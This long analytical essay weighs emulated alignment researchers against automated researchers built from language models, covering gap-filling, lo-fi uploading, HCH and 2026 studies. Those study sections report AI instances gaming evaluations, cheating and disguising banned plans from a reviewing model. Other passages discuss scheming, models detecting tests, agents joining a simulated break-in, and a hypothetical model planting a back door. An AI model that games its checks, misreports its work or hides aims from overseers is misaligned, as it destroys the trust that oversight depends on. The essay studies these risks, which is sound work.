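The author estimates that spending $100 million before general AI arrives would save only 0.3 months of a twelve-month project. Even with the most favourable value of *h*, one in twelve, the formula gives 0.9%, and the author settles on 0.3% as more realistic. The author puts the chance that emulations are useful at all at 10%, and the chance of a halt if they are useful at 10% as well. The author also assumes that having emulations before the halt collapsed would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying these three figures by the 0.3% gives the reduction in existential risk from the $100 million, which is 0.0003 percentage points, or three in a million.

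Each of these numbers is a guess, and doubling any one of them doubles the result. The calculation also addresses a funder's question, not the team's. If a halt lasted for decades, saving a week or two would be worthless, but good emulations might still be very useful, and somebody would have to decide whether to believe them.

### Filling the gaps

The least drastic shortcut is to scan most of the brain and use machine learning to fill in the rest. Some gap-filling is probably unavoidable. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits on recording whole mammalian brains to force modellers to extrapolate from partial data.

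Lisa Thiergart suggested a way to find out how much scanning a project could safely skip. Modellers would scan only part of a tissue sample, have an AI system reconstruct the rest, and check whether the reconstruction's activity was statistically indistinguishable from recordings of the living tissue. They could then scan less and less of the sample until the match failed. She pointed out that they might still miss something important that didn't show up in the recordings.

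Filling in missing data weakens the grounds for trusting a copy, but how much depends on what is missing. If a type of neuron responds in much the same way in everybody, modellers can learn its behaviour from other brains and lose little. But they cannot learn from other brains the strengths of the synapses that changed as the original researcher learned her field. An AI system would fill those in with typical values, making the copy a little more like an average person.

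The training target matters too. Modellers could train the missing parts to reproduce recordings of the original's brain, or train them until the whole copy performed well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an online essay apparently by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the commenter who had objected to davidad's argument from reaction times, warns against the second method because it is much easier to find a learning rule that works than to find the one that people have. A project that settled for any working rule could produce a copy that was just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly drifted away as it learned by inhuman rules. Such a copy might do well on tests of skill, so the team could wrongly conclude that the training had made it more faithful.

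Sandberg proposed a test with a known answer, which he called the "neural pretty printer". Researchers would take an artificial network whose workings they knew, convert it into realistic model neurons, fold those into a three-dimensional shape and produce a simulated scan with the usual faults. They would then check whether their methods could recover the original network. This would show how often gap-filling succeeds, but only for mechanisms the researchers knew about when they built the test.

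### Training on brain activity or behaviour

A cheaper approach would skip most of the copying. The organiser of the 2023 dialogue asked whether somebody could "just" train a very large network to predict a person's brain activity, much as a language model learns to predict text. Thiergart thought a network the size of GPT-4 or its successor might manage it with enough good recordings, but there aren't enough. She also worried that the result would be powerful without being reliably human. It might match a human brain's outputs in familiar situations but behave unpredictably in new ones.

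Suppose all the recordings come from papers that took the original researcher about two hours to check. A network could learn that she stops when no untested assumption remains, or that she stops after two hours, because both rules fit the recordings. A network that had learned the second rule would approve an alignment method after two hours even if the method needed five years of study.

davidad agreed that this was a serious risk, though he thought brain activity was slightly better training material than words, because it reveals more about the processes that produce them. He contrasted both with a scan of the mechanism itself. If modellers have the mechanism, they can calculate what it will do in a new situation, whereas a trained network has only examples to generalise from.

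Sandberg was more optimistic about telling a human-like system from an imitation. He cited Daniel Dennett's principle that the simplest way to fake many things is to be the real thing. If a network has to match a person in enough different situations, the simplest solution may be to think as she does. He also expected that practice in catching language models that only seem to understand would help researchers design better tests. The principle is plausible when the situations are varied enough, but nobody knows how many would be enough to reproduce a researcher's judgement, and the situations that matter most to the team are ones she was never in.

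"Lo-fi uploading" goes furthest in this direction. A commenter on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* described it after joining a workshop group on the idea with the writer Gwern Branwen. The commenter argued that people who only want a copy that functions like the original should aim for that directly instead of trying to model every protein.

The plan begins with mice. Researchers would fill a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors and build a detailed simulation of it. They would then train a network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved just like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans, so that researchers could eventually combine behaviour, recordings and scans of the same individual. The commenter thinks this doesn't strictly require any neuroscience, although knowing how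 brains are organised would make the training much cheaper.

The idea rests on the claim that a system's behaviour indirectly encodes the structure that produced it, so a network trained on enough behaviour can recover at least some of that structure. But a person's behaviour provides very little data compared with the detail in their brain. By the memo's estimate, describing the synapses of a human brain takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day for 50 years, at a generous ten bits of information per word, produces about 3 × 10⁹ bits, roughly one six-millionth as much. Proponents can fairly reply that most of the synaptic detail is irrelevant or common to all people, and that video and brain recordings would add a lot of data. But then the copy's resemblance to a particular researcher depends on whether the recordings happened to capture what made her judgement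 unusual.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that anybody could verify such a copy, because even a complex model might have missed something subtle.

| Cheaper route | What the team takes from the original | What training supplies | Why the team might still trust the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap-filling | Most of her wiring and some of her chemistry | The parts the scan missed | Her track record, if the filled-in parts are much the same in everyone |
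| Training on brain activity | Recordings of her neurons | The whole mechanism | It predicts recordings that it did not train on |
| Lo-fi uploading | Her behaviour, plus any recordings and scans | The whole mechanism | It has behaved like her in tests |

A team with a good emulation could use a similar method to make a version that is cheaper to run, training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The emulation could produce as much training data as the team could afford. The memo's author guesses that this would work fairly well for predicting the next few seconds of behaviour. To capture how someone's beliefs change over years, the team might first have to run the original emulation for years. If the emulation were conscious, the team would be putting a person through those years to train her replacement.

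### How unfinished emulations could speed up AI

A poor copy of a researcher might mislead the team that made it. The methods used to make it could also help other people build dangerous AI before emulation is ready.

Years ago, in an online reply to Gwern, someone who was apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled a series of workshops at which "literally everyone" had wished that uploads could come before general AI. He had no objection to high-fidelity uploads, but he worried that the neuroscience needed for them seemed very likely to produce brain-inspired AI first. Such an AI would have neither a human upbringing nor accurately copied human emotions. Another commenter agreed that this was a risk but wasn't convinced it was so certain, and had yet to see anyone compare it with the small chance that a project to build safe AI would succeed before its rivals.

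*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but that researchers will master the parts of the brain that are easy to measure and model years before the much harder ones. Along the way they will produce partial emulations, which capture some of the brain's useful workings without copying a person, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron learns. AI developers would probably use these first, because they have more money and more experience in turning such ideas into products. If more powerful AI is likely to kill everyone, as the author believes, then emulation research does harm when it gets anywhere between 5% and 95% of the way, which is where the author expects most projects to stop.

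The author considers three ways to avoid this problem. A project could keep its work secret, but it would need so many people for so long that something would probably leak. It could leave out the slow changes through which neurons learn, but the copy would then be accurate for about a minute and no more useful than a language model. Or it could copy the brain without trying to understand it. The author doubts this can work in practice, and adds that anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one.

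Byrnes has a similar doubt about copying without understanding, although he wishes it were possible. In a 2023 essay, he described his ideal emulation as an unreadable block of data that could run one smart, kind person and broke if anyone changed it. If modellers understood how the copy worked, they would be better at finding its defects, but other people could use the same knowledge to make it ten times bigger or replace all its human drives with a wish to raise a company's share price. He guessed that at most a couple of years would separate the first emulations of this kind from AI built on the same principles. In the comments, he added that blind copying would also take far too much computing power. He said that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed if it simulates every transistor.

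The essay's weakest point is the lack of precedent. Its author has the impression that AI developers have so far taken few ideas from neuroscience, and attributes this to neuroscience not having got far enough. That may be true, but it would be hard to disprove. An appendix to the memo estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about one day. The essay and the memo are compatible, because the memo extrapolates from the past, while the essay is about a project that has nearly succeeded. A small grant for mapping fly brains could be harmless even if a large project close to emulating a human was very dangerous.

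### Mapping the brain for other reasons

Byrnes shares the essay's view of organisations that aim for a complete human emulation, but is enthusiastic about some connectome projects. He divides the brain into two main parts. The cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would love to copy. The "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus, contains a few thousand small and very different groups of neurons that produce innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and, he thinks, compassion.

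He argues that a map of the whole brain would add little to what people know about the cortex, because its circuits repeat and thousands of small studies have already examined them. The map would be much more useful for understanding the innate drives. Researchers work out about ten of the groups of neurons behind those drives a year, and at that rate they would need centuries to finish. If they understood how the brain makes people care about each other, they might be able to give an AI system similar motives. Developers don't need that knowledge to make AI more capable, so they are unlikely to discover it on their own.

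The essay's author replied that such work was probably safe and worth somebody's time, but that it wouldn't solve alignment. In his view, knowing whether an AI system will keep its good motives as it changes itself requires understanding how intelligence works, and research on that is dangerous. He also distrusts the bargain of accepting slightly faster AI progress in exchange for safety research, because people have made it before with bad results. He now thinks a well-known paper he co-wrote, on how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical claims, probably should not have been published.

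Byrnes answered that past failures are a reason for suspicion, but somebody still has to examine each case. They seem to disagree mainly about how long people can delay advanced AI. If treaties and social pressure could hold it back for a long time, even a small acceleration would be a serious harm. Byrnes thinks a delay that long is extremely unlikely, so he would rather learn what he can in the time available. He has the better argument on his specific proposal, because he says which knowledge would help and why AI developers would have little use for it. But his argument is for studying brains, and it does little to support a project to copy alignment researchers.

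In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued that emulation would probably be safer if it came early, because computers would still be slow, making its effects gradual. Much of the opportunity for a gradual start may already have passed. By the memo's figures, the world's AI chips could have run about 900 human emulations at the end of 2025 and could run 5,000 by the end of 2027. If the first emulation arrives in the 2040s, it could therefore be copied a very large number of times almost at once.

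Eckersley and Sandberg also suggested, more tentatively, that it might be safer to scan brains before understanding them fully, because the first emulations would then be more numerous. Scanning first would also give AI developers fewer ideas to borrow. But a team that copied a researcher without fully understanding her brain would be least able to work out why the copy disagreed with her.

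## Comparison with alignment researchers built from language models

The team may not need to copy anybody's brain, because AI companies already use systems built from language models for parts of alignment research. A system that does such research with little or no human help is called an automated alignment researcher. The same five questions apply to it and to an emulated researcher: what it copies, what people can test it against, how its defects would show, whether its copies share errors, and when it will be available.

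Developers build an automated researcher by training a neural network to predict text by an enormous number of people, then adjusting it to finish tasks and give answers that graders approve of. Because it isn't a copy of a particular person, testers can check whether its work is correct but not whether a trusted original would have done the same. All instances of one model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Automated researchers already exist, while emulated researchers are probably decades away.

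### Judging the work and judging the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how people could come to rely on such systems. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. The term comes from Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. A safe superintelligence would qualify as an alignment MVP, so an MVP cannot be harder to build, and Carlsmith expects it to be much easier.

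To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check what it says or find out who wrote it and how they worked. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and notes that people usually mix them. A reviewer often has good evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer, but has less evidence of this for an AI system. The system may have learned to cheat on its tests (reward hacking) or to tell reviewers what they want to hear (sycophancy), or the reviewer may have no idea how to interpret its work.

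Emulating a researcher is a way to decide whether to trust work that nobody can judge directly, by judging the person who produced it. A trained language model lacks a known person's track record, but researchers can study how it behaves on work they can check, try to predict how it will behave on work they can't, and examine its internal workings.

How much people can rely on judging the work itself depends on the kind of research. Research is easiest to judge when the goal is to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. Most experimental work is harder to judge because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. But later experiments can show that they were wrong. Carlsmith thinks science has a good enough record with this kind of work to justify optimism about "empirical" alignment research.

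He is more worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats, criticising a plan that nobody can test yet, or assembling an overall case that a system is safe. People can judge this work only by thinking and arguing, without ever seeing the answer. He quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists, who fund much of the work on AI risk, spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. In Yudkowsky's view, both men were honest and people still couldn't tell who was right. The verdict the team wants from its emulated researcher is largely conceptual in this sense.

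Carlsmith is still hopeful, mainly because he thinks an alignment MVP can be built mostly through empirical research. Automated empirical researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself, such as testing whether people judge an argument better after hearing two AI systems debate it. They could also do far more work on the internals of neural networks, where researchers can read and change every number, which neuroscientists can't do in a living brain. He expects companies to pay for some of this anyway, because a model that flatters or cheats is also unsuitable for designing products or curing cancer.

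The step from experiments to conceptual questions is the weakest part of this plan. Testing whether debate helps people judge philosophy requires philosophical questions with known answers, which Carlsmith concedes are hard to find. He also worries that a model might be scheming, meaning that it pursues power while hiding its aims. If the only capable models were schemers, he would prefer to look for another plan. Failing that, he would use them only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and only until that work produced a way to rule out scheming.

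He mentions emulation as an alternative but thinks it unwise to rely on it, because people would probably have to hold back AI development for a long time to wait for it, and he doubts they would.

### The circularity objection

A common objection to automating alignment research is that it is circular. To check that an automated researcher is aligned, people have to know what an aligned system looks like, and that is partly what they want the researcher to find out. Automating the tests helps only partly, because a program can search thousands of conversations for deception only after someone has defined it, and there is no independent way to check that the definition is right.

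Carlsmith accepts a limited version of this. If people can't build an alignment MVP without a great deal of conceptual help from AI, that help can't come from an alignment MVP. He hopes to avoid this circularity by at first requiring people only to recognise research as good as their best colleagues produce, which is easier than recognising a safe superintelligence.

Another reply is to stop requiring proof that an AI system is aligned before delegating research to it. Scientists rely on results they have never reproduced, because they trust the colleagues who reported them. Perhaps people could rely on an AI system in a similar way if it handled unusual cases predictably and let them correct it. But the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that trust among scientists depends on holding each other responsible, and that nobody can hold an AI system responsible.

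People also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found nothing egregious in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo still declined to give a formal assessment, because the model said so often that it was being tested that its good behaviour was weak evidence.

An emulation would also know about its tests, since the original helped to prepare them. But the team can test a copy without any theory of alignment, because it needs to know only what the original would have said. The team still has to decide whose views on alignment are right when it chooses whom to copy.

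### What automated researchers achieve when they have a score

Anthropic ran an early trial on a problem with a single score, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026). A weak model had to teach a stronger one which of two chat responses was better. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant the stronger model reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

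The best method scored 0.94 when the researchers moved it to mathematics, but only 0.47 on computer code. When Anthropic tried it on one of its production models, the improvement was about half a point and not statistically significant. The instances had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and revealing private information. For each failure, five automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher read a survey of earlier work, proposed a way to train a small language model, and wrote a short paper about the method before seeing any results.

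Another Claude model then read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. Approved methods got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, using the formula

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The automated researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. The study also excluded methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

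Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the failure in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

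Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, and the automated result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. They also found that automated researchers did no better when they started from a human's idea.

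Of the 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. In most of these, the researchers resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight they tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision about what counted as cheating, so the 2.4% could leave out tricks that both it and the researchers were inclined to excuse.

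The instances in the study also proposed similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. The instances could read each other's results, which explains some of the agreement, but the five instances working in parallel clearly did not give five independent opinions.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. That is impressive for so few examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising against the same audit used to score it.

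Anthropic announced this study as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The paper's current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better. Chen and colleagues say that the result may not extend to research that is hard to check, and that an automated researcher has nothing to improve if nobody has measured the failure.

Work on making models more capable shows the same pattern. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that spent 104 hours and about $12,000 training a small model that had previously been trained only to predict text. Its score on six tasks rose from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version trained by the model's developer. On a matching set of tasks held back from the agents, it scored 48.2, against 47.9 for the developer's version. According to the paper, agents should be able to do this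 for anyone who can automatically score the behaviour they want. Nobody yet has an automatic way to score how good a model's judgement about alignment is.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that came without a score, the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model learned to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra money for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

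One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had surveyed the literature and done all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. But the agents were bad at deciding what to try and when they had done enough. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

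The agents also had an AI reviewer, which accepted none of their drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never reconsidered the basic design.

One of the human authors, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. This habit would be dangerous in a safety review, where an agent that tried six attacks on a monitoring tool without success might report that nobody can defeat the tool.

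Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents started with attractive claims and honestly dropped them when the results contradicted them. They resembled the emulation that is highly competent and has decent values but is too easily satisfied with its own work. Unlike with the emulation, any expert who read the agents' papers could see this fault.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Repeating one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults. The study's collaborators predicted the results poorly. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, and the group's median forecast was a 30% chance that the papers would receive a weak acceptance or better. Newer models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test, may well do better.

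OpenAI's own figures also show agents doing a lot of work under human direction. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once in more than half the cases. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output.

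OpenAI made these measurements itself and used an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many that depend on judgement. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, a step beyond the intern, by March 2028.

The most recent study, *Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026), found that people still played a pivotal part when agents created new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. People may still contribute most by deciding what to measure, which could explain why human ideas did not help automated researchers fix alignment failures in an earlier study, where people had already chosen the benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents are not good enough at locating where an AI system has cheated.

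### Mistakes that reviewers miss

As an automated researcher improves, its mistakes may get harder to see. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could lead people to release a dangerous AI system even if no model tried to sabotage the work.

Their main worry is training on human approval. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in a large project and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If training removes nine-tenths of the mistakes that reviewers catch and none of the others, 28 mistakes remain. Reviewers will miss 20 of those, or 71%, compared with 20% before training. The work has improved, but reviewers now find only 8 mistakes instead of 80, so they have much less reason to suspect the 20 they miss.

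Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, and a reviewer might not think to check it.

A team can also go wrong when it combines correct results. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the next model is safe as if it is scheming, and the team starts with even odds. If the results are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as a single result, the chance is still 33%. Papers by copies of one emulated researcher would create the same problem.

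Running many tests also does not guarantee that they cover the right things. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in one version of a model. Yet that version showed a strong tendency to join in a simulation of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

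### Imitating a researcher from her writing

Some people have hoped to copy a particular researcher without scanning her brain. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, one online proposal was to train the best available language model on everything that an alignment researcher, or a whole group such as MIRI, had written. People could then ask the model how a safety measure might fail, and build a new version whenever a better language model came out. A commenter suggested asking the researcher the same questions and having her rate how well the model could substitute for her.

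That test has one advantage over any test of an emulation, because the original researcher is still alive and can answer new questions for years, including ones nobody thought of when building the copy. But the model learns from what she wrote down, and language-model copies of people do best on questions those people have more or less answered already.

Carlsmith discusses a similar idea, in which a model imitates an expert named Bob so well that people can trust it to act as Bob would where they can't check the answer. This would give them a fast route to an alignment MVP, but he calls it a very open question whether it can work without training on Bob's thoughts as well as his words.

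Nate Soares thinks a language model trained to imitate an alignment researcher would probably be either useless or dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out their disagreement in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). They imagined a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3. It first learns to predict text, then gets about ten rounds of further training to act exactly as one alignment researcher, Alice, would. They agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice should be safe, but disagreed about what this training would produce.

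Soares argues that important research requires certain habits, such as asking what one is trying to achieve, removing obstacles, and gaining resources and options. A model that can predict what a human researcher will do at the edge of human knowledge must have learned these habits, which are useful for almost any goal. A model without them would produce work that looked like the researcher's on the surface but made no progress.

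Soares thinks Alice's restraint is much harder to learn. She does not murder strangers for their money, but an intelligent person who secretly wanted to take over the world would not do so either, because it would be a poor way to start. Imitating her behaviour therefore does little to teach the model her real values. In unfamiliar situations, the model would detect and correct failures in its habits for getting things done, but nothing would correct a flaw in its restraint. Soares was about 85% confident in this general picture.

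In one of his examples, a model that is slightly bad at philosophy concludes that Alice is selfish at heart and would secretly put a back door into a supposedly aligned AI. He calls the example implausible, but points out that the conclusion would fit plenty of the training data if the model isn't running an emulation of Alice. A successful emulation would not have to guess her values from her behaviour, because it would contain whatever produced those values.

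Karnofsky's first main reply was that avoiding obviously terrible actions is a low standard, which a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach. His second was that alignment research may need much less soul-searching than Soares thinks, so a system that was rather stupid in other ways might do it very well. Karnofsky said that Soares should change his mind if AI systems like those of the time began to write alignment papers as good as the respectable ones he listed, without becoming dangerous.

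The results from 2026 don't settle the disagreement between Karnofsky and Soares. The agents that reduced alignment failures did useful work and showed no sign of grand ambitions, as Karnofsky would expect, but their task was to improve scores. The agents that attempted open-ended questions produced work that looked like research but had little substance, which fits Soares's description of a useless imitator. Today's models are also further from pure imitation than the one Karnofsky and Soares discussed, because developers now train them heavily to complete tasks.

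A later reviewer of the discussion noticed that Karnofsky seemed to be relying on an imperfect copy. A very accurate model of a person might do drastic things if that person would do them in the same position. A poor model might be useless, and nobody knows whether any level of accuracy in between is safe. The reviewer also doubted that an accurate simulation would be safe, because many people would abuse unlimited power.

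### A tree of people and a person in a formula

Christiano has proposed two ways to use a person's judgement without building a copy of her. One is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a person answers a question with the help of assistants. Each assistant is another instance of the same person with assistants of her own, and so on without end. Nobody could build this infinite tree of assistants, so developers would train a model to approximate it. They would have the person answer questions with the current model as her assistant, train the model to give the same answers by itself, and repeat.

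Even a six-level tree in which everyone has ten assistants would contain 111,111 people. If each person worked for an hour, the tree could do about 55 working years of labour in roughly six hours. But HCH depends on factored cognition, and the experiments on that have not been encouraging.

Bowkis and colleagues identify two further problems with schemes of this kind. Some of the pieces still require judgement, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to the next. The answers are also probabilities that depend on shared assumptions, and no existing method combines such probabilities properly. In HCH everyone in the tree is the same person, so her blind spots would appear at every level. Developers could compare the model's answers to short questions with the living person's, but nobody could check the tree's final answer this way.

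Christiano's earlier idea, from 2012, was a formal version of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for working out what is good instead of a list of good things. He defined a particular human mathematically, for instance as the simplest program that fits detailed measurements of her brain, and placed her in an imaginary world where she has an enormous computer and as much time as she likes to think. Whatever goal she eventually writes down becomes the AI's goal. Nobody runs this process, so the AI has to estimate what she would write.

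This proposal avoids scanning a whole brain but still depends on fidelity. Many programs would fit any limited set of measurements of a person, and the simplest might not think as she does. The reviewer of the Soares discussion mentions that, for any imitation, the best-fitting program might describe a world where somebody hostile is simulating the person, instead of the ordinary world. The imaginary human would also spend far longer alone with one problem than any emulated researcher, and if the AI guessed her conclusion wrongly, nobody could find out. Christiano himself has said he does not consider the proposal an adequate solution.

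### Does a copied brain deserve more trust at the start?

The usual argument for trusting a copied brain before a language model is that people have long experience of human minds and only a few years' experience of language models. Another is that a copy's defects may be easier to notice. Copying errors may cause obvious mistakes as well as hidden ones, whereas training a language model on human approval removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the hidden ones.

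Much of this advantage disappears if modellers keep adjusting a copy until it passes its tests, because this selects for defects that the tests don't reveal. Gap-filling would probably involve a lot of such adjustment.

The case for a trained model is that people can already learn a great deal about it. Chen and colleagues were able to check 1,601 research attempts for cheating, and it will be a long time before anyone has that many from an emulation. Making a language model also doesn't require anyone to die. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips for their experiments. An hour of an emulation's thought would cost at least 2,000 times as much, by the 2026 memo's estimate.

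How much an emulation's head start in trust matters depends on how good the tests are. Suppose the team gives a new emulation a 60% chance of having sound judgement and a language model a 30% chance. Suppose also that researchers with sound judgement pass a good test 95% of the time, and those without it pass 50% of the time. If the model passes two such tests, and they are independent, the team should trust it slightly more than an untested emulation. If researchers with poor judgement pass 90% of the time, the model would have to pass 24 tests to earn more trust than the untested emulation.

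Most benchmarks are weak tests of judgement, because an agent can do well on them by being good at engineering. Asking agents to answer the questions behind unpublished papers is a much better test, and anyone with a willing author and several thousand dollars can run it. So far language models have failed it. On the invented numbers above, two failures of a good test would cut the team's trust in the model from 30% to less than 1%, so a few good tests could change that trust a lot in either direction.

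Language models are the better choice for work that others can check, because they are already useful and their mistakes do limited harm. An emulation known to be faithful would deserve more trust than any current model to judge whether a method is safe. But the first emulations will not be known to be faithful, so a language model that had passed dozens of open-ended trials, set by people who disagree about alignment, would be a better candidate than a new emulation with almost no record of its own.

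| Proposal | What it copies | What people can test it against | How defects would show | Shared errors | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emulated researcher | The workings of one person's brain | Answers and recordings from before the scan | Poor skill shows in failed work; poor judgement may show only after a wrong verdict | Copies share one original and one copying method | Probably decades away |
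| Automated alignment researcher | Patterns in many people's writing, altered by training on tasks and approval | Benchmarks, experiments and expert reviewers | Failed tests and rejected papers; mistakes that reviewers tend to miss stay hidden | Instances share weights, and different models often err alike | Now, for checkable work |
| Model trained on one researcher's writing | What she has written down | The living researcher | She disagrees with it; on questions new to her, perhaps not at all | Instances share weights and her published opinions | Now, in a crude form |
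| HCH, approximated by training | One person's answers to short questions | The living person, one short question at a time | Wrong short answers are visible; badly combined ones may not be | The same person answers at every level | Small experiments only |
| Indirect normativity | A mathematical definition of one person | Measurements of her, but not her final answer | They probably would not | Everything depends on one definition of one person | On paper since 2012 |
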